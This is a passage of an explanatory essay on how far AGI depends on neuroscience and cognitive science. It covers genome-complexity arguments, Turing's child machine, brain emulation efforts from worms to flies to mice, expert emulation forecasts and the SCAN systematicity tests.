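- Much of it is repetitive, so it compresses to about 50 million bytes.
- About half of that concerns the brain, which leaves 25 million bytes, or about a million lines of code.

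He said the brain gets so many connections from so few instructions by repeating similar modules about a billion times in the cortex. In Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, where his estimate is 23 million bytes, he adds that the genome sets off processes that begin randomly and then organise themselves.

The biologist PZ Myers had already attacked the estimate in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, where he denies that the genome contains the brain's design at all. Genes code for proteins, and the brain develops as billions of cells respond to one another and to their surroundings. One of his examples is RHEB, a protein of only 184 amino acids. Biologists could not work out its function from its sequence, so they found it by changing the protein and watching what happened to other proteins. In a second post, *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, Myers (2010) compares Kurzweil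 to someone who counts the transistors in an Intel processor and announces that this limits the complexity of all the software that will ever run on it.

Each of them is partly right. In information theory, the complexity of a thing is the length of its shortest complete description, and for an adult brain

description of the brain ≤ genome + whatever reads the genome + everything that happens to the brain

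Kurzweil counts only the first term. The second includes the cell and the chemistry of proteins, without which the 25 million bytes of genome would be useless. The third includes a lifetime of experience. Kurzweil concedes that experience adds a great deal, but points out that AI systems can learn too. This answers the comparison with Intel well, because that comparison assumes that someone has to write all the software by hand.

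The estimate has a more basic limitation. Even if the design of a brain does fit in a million lines of code, its length doesn't indicate how many years people will need to write it. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) notes that Kurzweil and Myers both accept that nobody can work out the brain from the genome alone.

Myers added that nobody had even solved protein folding, the problem of predicting a protein's shape from its sequence. He also predicted that by 2020 no computer would be able to derive all of an unknown protein's functions from its sequence, and he was right. But in 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold, a neural network, predicted the shapes of most of the proteins in a blind test about as accurately as laboratory methods. AlphaFold learned from known structures, and its designers did not need a full theory of how proteins fold.

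### Deutsch's missing idea

A year after this exchange, Deutsch argued that AGI research lacked philosophy. In his essay *Creative Blocks*, which the Oxford Martin School (2012) posted in abridged form, he argued that AGI must be possible because of the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, but that the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades. He blamed a false theory of knowledge, which he thought neither computer science nor neurophysiology would correct.

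Deutsch thinks people are distinguished by their creativity, meaning their ability to produce new explanations. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people gain knowledge by guessing, criticising their guesses and dropping the ones that fail, rather than by extracting it from observations. Deutsch says that trying to build a machine that turns experiences, rewards and punishments into ideas is like treating infections by balancing the bodily humours.

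He nevertheless thought that a single idea might be enough. He argued that because humans have this creativity and apes do not, the information needed for it must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. This argument has a flaw similar to the one in Kurzweil's estimate. Those differences work only in something that already has most of an ape's brain. They may show that the step from ape to human was short, but an engineer starts from a computer, which lacks what the ape's brain already provided.

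Evolution is also a problem for Deutsch, since it produced creative people without being guided by any theory of knowledge. He could answer that random variation and natural selection are a kind of guessing and criticism. But a training process that makes small changes to a network and keeps those that help would then count as guessing and criticism too, so engineers might build a machine that works as Popper described without knowing his theory.

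The AI systems that proved famous theorems in 2026 came from the sort of training Deutsch dismissed. Either such training can produce creativity, or proving the Riemann hypothesis does not require creativity in his sense. His later remarks suggest the second. In 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked him about a future GPT-8 that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose the problem and how it solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. The choice of problem matters to him because he regards thinking as mainly "choosing motivations". Mathematicians had chosen the Riemann hypothesis long before Claude worked on it, so that proof would not pass his test.

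### Teaching a machine instead of designing it

Turing (1950) had proposed a way around the need for a theory six decades earlier. He guessed that a program able to pass for a person in written conversation would need about a billion binary digits of storage. At his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day, sixty people might finish it in fifty years if they never threw anything away. He remarked, "Some more expeditious method seems desirable."

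Turing suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". Engineers would try one child machine, see how well it learned, change it and try again. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a remedy. He also expected that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

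Turing saw that rewards and punishments would not be enough to teach a machine, because on their own they can convey only about as much information as the number given. The machine would need another channel, such as language. Developers of language models have ended up with a similar arrangement. They first train a model to predict text, where every word provides a correction, and then train it with rewards.

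He underestimated the number of blank sheets. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion adjustable numbers, which at 16 bits each take up 2.8 trillion bits, nearly three thousand times his guess. But he was right that the mechanism could be small. Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) that a programmer can specify a network that learns to recognise objects in fewer than 100 lines of code, though those lines rely on libraries containing far more code, as a genome relies on a cell. The trained network, however, consists of millions of numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them how it distinguishes a cat from a dog.

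Compressing the network does not help much. In 2016 Song Han and colleagues shrank the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest by a factor of 35, from 240 megabytes to 6.9, without making it less accurate, but that still leaves millions of numbers. Lillicrap and Kording conjecture that brains are similar, in that the rules by which they develop and learn may be much simpler than what they end up containing. If so, engineers might need to discover only those rules, or others that work as well.

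#### The bitter lesson

The computer scientist Richard Sutton went further and argued that building human understanding into machines usually holds them back. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he reviews seventy years of AI research and finds the same pattern repeatedly. Researchers build in what they know about a problem, which helps at first. Then progress stalls, and a more general method that can use much more computing power does better.

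In chess, most researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Search and learning by self-play succeeded in Go about twenty years later. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers discarded hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes once large networks could learn their own. Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that people should build in only general methods for discovering those contents.

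The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that these successes still relied on human ingenuity, such as the design of convolutional networks. Sutton acknowledges that vision systems still use convolution, so the two disagree partly about how much design counts as building in knowledge.

A more important limit is that all of Sutton's examples have a clear score. Mathematics has one too, but many kinds of work, such as nursing, do not. Engineers who have a reliable score can improve a system without knowing why their changes work. When there is no such score, they need another way to tell whether a change helped, such as a theory of the task.

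### How hard it is to understand a working system

If engineers do need to understand the mind first, they may wait a very long time. Turing's paper illustrates why with a program he had written for the Manchester computer, which used 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict the next one, and doubted that it could be done in a thousand years.

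Thwaites, Soltan and colleagues (2017), in *The difficult legacy of Turing’s wager*, apply this to the brain. They argue that an investigator might have to test more candidate equations for the Manchester program than there are atoms in the observable universe, and even more for part of a brain. The first figure is plausible, since even if each unit of storage held only one bit, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible programs, or about 10³⁰¹, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. But these figures assume that the investigator tests candidates one by one, which scientists rarely do. Thwaites and colleagues recommend looking for basic principles of the cortex because a good principle rules out many equations at once.

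Turing used his program to answer a different argument, that humans cannot be machines because nobody can find the laws that govern their behaviour. The program obeyed exact laws that nobody could find by watching it, so failing to find laws is poor evidence that there are none.

#### The microprocessor experiment

Turing's investigator sees only inputs and outputs, but neuroscientists can also measure what happens inside. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested how much that helps. They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip with about 3,500 transistors used in early home computers, while it ran the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They could record every transistor at every moment, which no neuroscientist can do with the cells of a human brain. Engineers also know exactly how the chip works, so the findings could be checked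 against a correct answer.

They then analysed the chip as neuroscientists analyse brains. They disabled one transistor at a time, as a researcher might study the effects of an injury. Some transistors were necessary for only one of the games, because each performs a simple operation that the other games do not need. A researcher who did not know this might mistakenly call one of them the "Donkey Kong transistor". They also found transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, though these had no special role in producing the picture. The methods identified some real features, such as the clock signal, but did not reveal how the chip processes information.

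The experiment shows that having all the data is not enough, at least with these methods. Neuroscience could still succeed, since brains differ from chips in ways that may make them easier or harder to study. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) proposes similar checks on artificial networks, which resemble brains more closely than chips do.

AI researchers face the same problem with those networks. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) observes that researchers know every connection in an artificial network, the rule that trained it and all its training examples, but still have to ask what it would mean to understand it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the study of language models' internal workings as "pre-paradigmatic", with many intriguing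 results and little agreement on a framework.

One of those results began when a researcher forgot to stop a training run before going on holiday. The network had seemed only to memorise its examples, but much later it suddenly began to answer new ones correctly. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small network that had made the same change added numbers on a kind of clock face, where the count returns to zero after 112. It had learned to treat the numbers as angles and combine them using trigonometry. Nobody had designed that method, and explaining it took careful work even though the network did only this one kind of addition.

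#### An intractability result about cognitive science

Patricia Rich and colleagues, including van Rooij, have argued that the difficulty is partly mathematical. *How Hard Is Cognitive Science?* (2021) treats cognitive scientists' work as the computational problem of finding a theory of cognition that could plausibly produce the behaviour they observe. Rich and colleagues considered several levels of explanation, from what a mind computes to how it does so, and proved that the problem is intractable at each level, or even uncomputable.

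Like the Ingenia theorem, this result does not show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases. Physicists have found good theories of many things even though inferring laws from data is intractable in general.

If the result does apply to human minds, its effect on AGI depends on Allen and Greaves's strongest premise, that engineers need a complete theory of cognition to build it. AGI may be out of reach if they do need one, but otherwise engineers may be able to continue their work even while cognitive scientists face an unsolvable problem.

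### What brain research and AI have taken from each other

Computer vision is the clearest case of AI borrowing from brain research. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from cells in the visual cortex of cats. They found "simple" cells that responded to an edge at a particular angle and place, and "complex" cells that responded to the same angle even if the edge moved a little. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built a network of alternating layers modelled on the two types. Yann LeCun and colleagues developed the idea further in 1989 by training a convolutional network to read handwritten postcodes, and a much larger network of this kind won the ImageNet contest in 2012.

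Engineers took only a layout from the brain. LeCun's network learned by backpropagation, which calculates how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly, and it is still unclear whether brains do anything similar. Neuroscience later benefited too. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that networks trained only to recognise objects also predicted the activity of cells high up in monkeys' visual systems, better than earlier models did.

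Temporal-difference learning is the best example of an idea that went from AI to neuroscience. Sutton, who later wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, described it in 1988, building on psychologists' theories of how animals learn. A learner keeps an estimate V of how much reward to expect from each situation, and corrects it using the error

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received, V(s) is the learner's estimate of future reward from the old situation, V(s′) is its estimate from the new one, and γ is a number up to 1 that discounts later rewards.

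Suppose a monkey sometimes gets a drop of juice worth 1. If the monkey expected 0, the error is +1. Once the monkey has learned that a light comes before the juice, the light raises its expectation from 0 to 1, so the error of +1 now occurs at the light. The later error is 1 − 1 = 0 if the juice arrives and 0 − 1 = −1 if it doesn't.

Wolfram Schultz had found that monkeys' dopamine cells fired when the animals received unexpected juice and, after training, when they received the signal that came before it. If the expected juice did not come, the cells fired below their usual rate. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague proposed that the cells were signalling a temporal-difference error. The equation they used to explain the recordings came from research on making machines learn.

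The study of the brain contributed much less to language models. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* traces statistical models of language to Claude Shannon's work on information theory in 1948. Shannon produced imitation English by opening a book at random, looking for the word he had just written down and copying the word that followed it. Google researchers working on machine translation introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. Its central operation, called "attention", calculates weighted averages and did not come from research on human attention. From then on, models improved mainly because companies used more text, more computing power and better training methods.

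Cognitive science did contribute to language models earlier in their history. The psychologist David Rumelhart helped popularize backpropagation in 1986, and in 1990 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman trained a small network to predict the next word in simple sentences and found that it had learned to group words into nouns and verbs. Both were trying to explain the mind. They contributed a way of learning to later language models, and neither needed a finished theory of what an adult knows to do so.

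### Allen and Greaves's premises after fifteen years

Allen and Greaves were right that faster computers would need better software, and their view of brain science has held up fairly well. Neuroscientists have learned a great deal since 2011, but they are still far from a detailed account of how people reason or understand a sentence.

Allen and Greaves's claim that AI research was unlikely to improve quickly has held up poorly. Their strongest premise, that nobody can create the software without a deep scientific understanding of cognition, is also much weaker than it was. Engineers have built systems that write working programs and prove theorems, yet the engineers understand neither human reasoning nor, in any detail, how the systems work. Programming and proving theorems are a large part of what Allen and Greaves thought would require such an understanding, though they are not all of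 cognition. A defender could still be right that the missing abilities need a theory, but should say which abilities and why, since people used to say the same about language.

The complexity brake probably exists, but Allen and Greaves overestimated its effect. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues reported in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Chips still improved roughly exponentially for decades because companies kept hiring more researchers. AI has also advanced on fast-growing budgets, so the brake may matter more if those budgets stop growing.

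None of this refutes their conclusion. Cost, regulation or some ability that nobody manages to train could still prevent AGI by 2045. But someone who expects that outcome now needs a reason other than how little scientists understand about the brain.

### Makeism

Van Rooij and colleagues object to a related assumption, which they call makeism. A makeist believes that if cognition is computation, people can make it on a computer, and that once they make it, they can explain it. Some makeists add that explaining cognition requires making it. The physicist Richard Feynman's remark "What I cannot create, I do not understand" is a popular version of this idea.

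They reject the first belief because of the Ingenia theorem, which does not support so strong a conclusion. Their objection to the second is better and does not need the theorem. A machine that behaved exactly like a person could be as hard to understand as a person, leaving its builders with two things to explain instead of one. It could also produce the same behaviour in a different way. A pocket calculator multiplies without error, but studying how it works would not explain why children find 7 × 8 harder than 5 × 5.

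Researchers can still get explanations of the brain from machines, as they did when they used temporal-difference learning to explain dopamine activity. But Schultz's recordings from monkeys gave neuroscientists their reason to believe the explanation, and a machine that learned well by the same equation could not have replaced those recordings.

Their point also counts against Allen and Greaves. If people can build a mind without being able to explain one, then cognitive scientists' failure to explain the mind is weak evidence that engineers will fail to build one.

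## Routes to AGI that depend on brain science

A slow decade in brain research would delay two routes to AGI. One is whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain and running a computer model of it that is accurate enough to behave as the brain would. The other is to find out how the brain learns and build a machine that learns the same way, without copying any particular brain. A slow decade would barely delay language models, because they draw little on neuroscience.

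### How emulation would work

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps in emulating a brain. Researchers first record neurons in a living animal, often by making the cells glow when they are active. They then preserve the brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections. Finally, programmers write equations for the neurons, link them as the map shows, and adjust the equations until the model's activity matches the recordings.

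Zanichelli and colleagues call a model an emulation only if it reproduces the internal causes of behaviour as well as the behaviour. A language model trained on a woman's diary might imitate her style, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary omits, it would probably invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. This difference matters a great deal to people who hope to preserve themselves, but less for AGI, which needs human abilities and not the memories of a particular person.

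Chalmers's argument that AGI is feasible relies on brain emulation because emulation seems to require no theory of intelligence. Emulation still requires a lot of other knowledge, since a connectome is far from a complete description of a brain.

### What a connectome leaves out

In the simplest widely used model, a neuron adds up incoming signals while its voltage leaks back towards a resting level:

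τ dVᵢ/dt = −(Vᵢ − V₀) + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sⱼ

Vᵢ is the voltage of neuron i, V₀ is its resting voltage, and τ sets how slowly Vᵢ leaks back toward V₀. The signal from neuron j is sⱼ, and wᵢⱼ is how strongly that signal affects neuron i. When Vᵢ reaches a threshold, neuron i fires and its voltage resets.

A connectome gives the number of synapses, or contact points, between two neurons, but wᵢⱼ also depends on how strong each synapse is. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, notes that a connectome omits this strength, the delay at each synapse and the electrical properties of each cell.

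It also omits most of the effects of neuromodulators, chemicals that change how neurons respond and can act on cells not directly connected to the one that released them. In one experiment on worms, researchers activated neurons one at a time and measured the effects on others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because some travelled outside the synapses.

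A connectome also omits the rules of plasticity, which determine how connections change with experience. It records the results of past learning, but an emulation without those rules might retain old memories and be unable to form new ones.

### Worms and flies

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons by the traditional count, or 300 according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Biologists published its connectome in 1986, after fifteen years of work, but nobody has yet emulated the worm. The best models reproduce a few behaviours. One of them, BAAIWorm (2024), simulates 136 neurons in a virtual body that zigzags towards food.

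The main obstacle to emulating the worm's nervous system is a shortage of recordings of neural activity. Networks trained on recordings from 284 worms could predict that activity for about 14 seconds. If predictions kept improving with more data at the same rate, reaching two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Part of the delay is also because few people work on the problem and the tools arrived late. But researchers have had a map of the worm's neural connections for four decades without producing an emulation, which is strong evidence that mapping is the easier part.

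The fruit fly has gone better. In 2024 the FlyWire project published the connectome of an adult fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, after 33 person-years of checking. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a model with drastic simplifications. They gave every neuron the same electrical properties and set

wᵢⱼ = ± W nᵢⱼ

where nᵢⱼ is the number of synapses, the sign depends on whether the neuron excites or inhibits others, and W is a single constant for the whole brain. W was the only number they fitted. The model still got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right, mainly about feeding and grooming.

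This is impressive, but flies are a favourable case. As Mineault notes, fly brains differ little from one another and their wiring largely determines the fly's behaviour, whereas learning shapes more of the mammalian cortex. Flies also do not have to learn to feed or groom.

#### The "uploaded" fly of 2026

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked to food, stopped to groom itself and ate. Carboncopies, a brain emulation foundation, said that Eon's chief executive then seemed to confirm that the company had uploaded a fly. The foundation called for agreed definitions and tests.

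Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. The team, which included Shiu, joined his brain model to an existing model of a fly's body. A handful of the brain model's output neurons steered the body, while a real fly has more than a thousand neurons that carry commands down from the brain. The team set the strength of each neuron's effect by hand, and controllers already trained to imitate real flies moved the legs. What the virtual fly saw hardly affected its behavior, and the model largely lacked learning and internal states such as hunger.

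Tuthill and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, showed why lifelike movement is poor evidence of a faithful brain model. They connected a worm's connectome to a fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between them. The result walked very realistically, even though worms have no legs, because the trained network made up for the mismatched brain. The model's internal activity would be better evidence. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* suggests looking for the ring of activity that tracks which way a real fly is facing.

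A newer connectome, of a male fly, should reduce the guesswork. It includes the nerve cord that links the brain to the body and covers about 166,700 neurons, according to *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026). Hobbyists soon used it to play video games, but Mineault found that most of the demonstrations he could check did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The simulated fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had been trained on one song and made little use of visual input.

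### From a cubic millimetre to a human brain

In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses detected by software, though people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. The consortium also recorded activity in the same tissue while the mouse was alive, which makes the map much more useful for modelling.

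A human brain has about 1.2 million times the volume of this cubic-millimetre block and about 700,000 times as many neurons (86 billion compared with 120,000).

Closing that millionfold gap would take six tenfold increases in the largest mapped volume. At one increase every five years, mapping would reach a human brain in about 30 years, and at one every ten years, in about 60. The faster rate is close to what current projects are attempting, since one team aims to image up to ten cubic millimetres of mouse brain in five years. It is uncertain whether anyone can repeat that six times, because the later steps need factories rather than laboratories. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that imaging a human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes.

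Human labour is a bigger obstacle to mapping a brain than imaging. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust report that estimated the cost for a mouse brain at $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for human checking. In a cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts spent more than 3.5 hours correcting each neuron. At that rate, correcting a whole human brain would take about 150 million working years, so software has to do nearly all of the work.

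Software is improving quickly. The full cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Mapping it for $10 billion would require a cost of about 12 cents per neuron.

More money may not be enough to make human brain emulation possible. Researchers have never recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, and Zanichelli and colleagues think this will probably never be possible in people. Anyone emulating a human brain would therefore have to infer how its neurons behave from their structure and chemistry, using rules learned in smaller animals. Nobody knows whether such rules will apply to humans, and it is hard to predict how long the research to find them will take.

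### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Earlier forecasts for simulating the brain were too optimistic. The neuroscientist Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005, and said in a 2009 talk that it would be possible to build a human brain within ten years. In 2013 the European Union launched the Human Brain Project, initially led by Markram, with a planned budget of about €1 billion over a decade. Its most famous aim was to simulate a human brain.

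Hundreds of neuroscientists signed a letter protesting the Human Brain Project in 2014, and the project later shifted towards shared tools and data. When it ended in 2023, it had produced a detailed atlas of the human brain and a computing service for researchers, but no working copy of a brain. Blue Brain's largest recent model covers 36 cubic millimetres of rat cortex, with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. That is about one neuron for every 20,000 in a human brain.

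The model's wiring is also partly guesswork. Blue Brain began before large connectomes existed, so the team placed neurons according to measured densities, connected those whose branches came close enough, and then removed connections until the totals looked realistic. Critics such as Yves Frégnac objected that this reproduces the statistics of a brain's wiring but not the wiring of any real brain. The model reproduced some activity recorded in animals, but many combinations of settings can produce similar activity, so a match does not show that the settings are correct.

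Computing power was not the main shortage. A group led by Lu has since simulated 86 billion simplified neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,012 graphics processors. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time. The group estimated the connections between neurons from brain scans made up of cubes three millimetres wide, but tested the simulation only on matching brain scans and predicting how people rated the emotional content of pictures.

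*Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (The Transmitter, November 2026) describes another approach, a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. Such a model may predict what a brain does without reproducing the causes, so it could be useful in medicine without being an emulation.

### When neuroscientists expect emulation

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists in 2024, including a small group who study the physical basis of memory. For each of three species, they asked for the years by which respondents were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that someone would have emulated at least one member. The table gives the median answers.

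| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* worm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The definition was strict, since an emulation's responses to the world had to be indistinguishable from the original's. The date for human emulation is very approximate because respondents had to choose from a list of years with nothing between 2095 and 2125. Only about 7% of the general neuroscientists and 12% of the memory specialists with working addresses replied.

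Some of the survey answers seem inconsistent. Respondents also estimated the probability that an emulation reproducing an animal's long-term memories would be possible in theory, given a complete map of its brain and detailed recordings of its cells. The median estimate was 62%, yet the median respondent was 90% confident of a human emulation by 2200. People should not be more confident that something will happen than that it is possible. Respondents may have imagined future methods that use more information, or may not have compared their answers.

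People closer to emulation research can sound more optimistic. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* calls human emulation "a matter of when, not if" and probably a few decades away. Neither the institute's estimate nor the survey was a forecast of AGI. But an emulated human would meet the definition of AGI, so these dates are estimates for one route to it, and another route could be faster.

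### Finding the brain's way of learning

Finding only the brain's learning method may require far less than a human connectome, especially if that method is as simple as Lillicrap and Kording suspect. The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed in 1978 that the whole cortex works by one common method. If so, mapping a few cubic millimetres of cortex might be enough to find it. The microprocessor experiment suggests, however, that even complete data may not reveal the method.

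Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld-computer company Palm and the research company Numenta, builds on Mountcastle's idea in *A Thousand Brains* (2021). He argues that the cortex consists of about 150,000 similar columns, each of which learns models of whole objects. When a finger explores a cup, for example, a column stores each sensation together with its location on the cup, and the columns then reach an answer by a kind of vote. On this view, current AI lacks models that it builds by moving around and continually updates.

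Hawkins needs to discover how the cells in a column keep track of location. A machine that used the same method might learn from little data, and AGI could then come sooner than the growth of training budgets suggests. But Hawkins has been developing these ideas for more than twenty years, and in 2025 the software based on them was still recognising a set of 77 household objects. Some biologists also doubt that columns are units of computation.

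#### Learning and steering

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers. The learning part includes the cortex and, by his estimate, makes up about 96% of the human brain's volume. It starts out with no useful knowledge. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate drives such as hunger, fear and the wish for company, and rewards the learning part based on these drives.

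Byrnes thinks language models depend too heavily on understanding that people have already written down, whereas human brains invented language and science with nobody to copy. He thinks the missing piece is the cortex's learning algorithm, which he expects to be fairly simple. In a 2025 essay he guessed that once a system using this kind of algorithm did anything impressive, between 0 and 30 person-years of further work would make it superintelligent, meaning far better than people at almost everything. If he is right, current trends are a poor guide to when AGI will arrive, because it might seem distant for years and then arrive very soon after one discovery.

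The mathematical results of 2026 count against his view of language models, because the models found proofs that nobody had written down. The results do not refute his view, because proving a famous conjecture is a smaller achievement than inventing mathematics.

The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone accepts much of this picture but puts more emphasis on the rewards. In 2016 Marblestone, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording proposed that brain areas learn from many different objectives, which change as a child grows. A newborn, for instance, might have a crude built-in detector for face-like patterns. Whenever the detector responds, the cortex receives a signal that a face is present, and it gradually learns to recognise faces far better than the detector can. Language models learn from a much simpler set of objectives, chiefly predicting the next word.

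Marblestone wants neuroscience to produce a list of the brain's objectives, and one way to get it is to map the circuits that produce them. He runs Convergent Research, which launched E11 Bio to make such maps cheaper. E11 Bio labels neurons with combinations of proteins so that software can recognise two separated fragments as parts of the same cell. Zanichelli and colleagues report that this made automatic tracing eight times as accurate. Progress on this route therefore depends partly on funding. It might not have to wait for a human map, since mice share many of our basic drives.

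#### The NeuroAI programme

In 2023 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and 26 co-authors, including Hawkins and Marblestone, published a broader programme called NeuroAI. They argued that AI lacks abilities that most animals have, such as moving skilfully through an unpredictable world, adapting to changes and using little energy. They proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to behave as capably as a real one. Researchers could start with simple species and work up to more complex ones.

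The programme calls for more research on neural circuits and for people trained in both fields. It does not depend on one decisive discovery, so it would probably bring AGI closer gradually, and passing the test for each species would be a visible milestone. The worm-brained fly shows that a machine could do well on such a test while working nothing like the animal internally. Such a machine would be useless as a biological model, but it might still meet an engineer's needs.

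Zador and Byrnes disagree about how much of the brain is innate. Zador argued in 2019 that animals learn less than AI researchers tend to assume, because evolution has encoded rules for useful wiring in the genome. A spider, for example, can hunt soon after it hatches. If the human cortex also begins with a lot of useful structure, an engineer who copied only its learning rule would get a much worse learner than a child. Comparing the connectomes of newborn and adult mammals could help settle the disagreement.

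### Whether engineers will get there first

Engineers may build AGI before neuroscientists finish the work these routes depend on. AI research has been ahead of neuroscience before, with temporal-difference learning. Byrnes himself accepts that AI researchers might find the cortex's algorithm by their own methods.

Far more people also work on AI than on brain emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 even including neighbouring fields. The surveyed neuroscientists' early date for a human brain emulation is 2075, which leaves engineers about fifty years to reach AGI another way.

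Brain science will determine when AGI arrives only if present methods stall and neuroscience then supplies what is missing before trial and error does. For example, someone who gives the first a 30% chance, and the second a 40% chance if the first happens, should put the probability of both at 12%. Someone who is sure that present methods will stall should put it at 40%. How much brain research matters to the timing of AGI therefore depends heavily on a judgement about whether present AI methods will stall, which brain research can inform only indirectly.

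AI is also speeding up neuroscience. In 2018 people needed about 11 hours to trace one fly neuron, and within a few years automated tracing had cut the human work to 19 minutes. Better AI could shorten every step towards emulation, including the search for rules that link a neuron's structure to its behaviour. But a system that could do most of that research by itself might already be close to AGI, in which case emulation would not be the first route to AGI.

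## What cognitive science says machines lack

Even engineers who ignore the brain can use cognitive science as a list of abilities their systems lack. Some claims about these missing abilities are now old enough to check, and two are specific enough to test by experiment. One is that neural networks cannot explain the orderly way people combine ideas. The other is that language models learn real languages no more easily than languages people could never acquire.

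### Systematic thought

Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) and contrasted it with learning from a phrase book. A traveller can memorise how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on it, but nobody has such gaps in their native language.

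Fodor and Pylyshyn explained this by arguing that thoughts have parts. A mind that represents "John loves the girl" as loves(John, girl) already has everything it needs for loves(girl, John). The neural networks of the time stored associations, and nothing in their design guaranteed that a network able to represent one of these thoughts could represent the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that the mind is not such a network, though a system of symbols might run on one.

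#### The SCAN tests

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, turned the argument into a test called SCAN, in which a network has to translate commands into sequences of actions. For example, "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. SCAN has 20,910 commands built from 13 words. When Lake and Baroni trained networks on a random 80% of the commands and tested them on the rest, the best network got 99.8% right.

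In a harder test, the training data included "jump" only on its own, along with all the combinations of the other verbs, such as "walk twice" and "run twice". A person who knows these commands can work out "jump twice" immediately. The best network got 1.2% of the new "jump" commands right. Adding eight different combinations with "jump" to the training data raised the score to 38%, and adding 32 raised it to 88%. The networks could learn to combine the word, but they needed many examples to do it.

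Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, later reported a network that passed. It was a small, standard transformer, but they changed the training. They gave it 100,000 exercises, each in a tiny invented language with its own rules. Each exercise provided some examples, and the network then had to interpret a new combination of words. Memorising word meanings did not help, because they changed from one exercise to the next.

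The study tested the network and 25 people on a new language of this kind, in which one word might mean a red circle and another "repeat three times". People gave the correct answer 80.7% of the time and the network 82.4%. On SCAN's "jump" test, this kind of training cut the error rate from 99.27% to 0.22%.

Lake and Baroni had trained the network to make typical human errors about as often as people did, which makes its match with people less striking. The network also got every answer wrong on the part of the SCAN benchmark that requires longer sequences of actions than any in the training data.

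#### The defenders' answer

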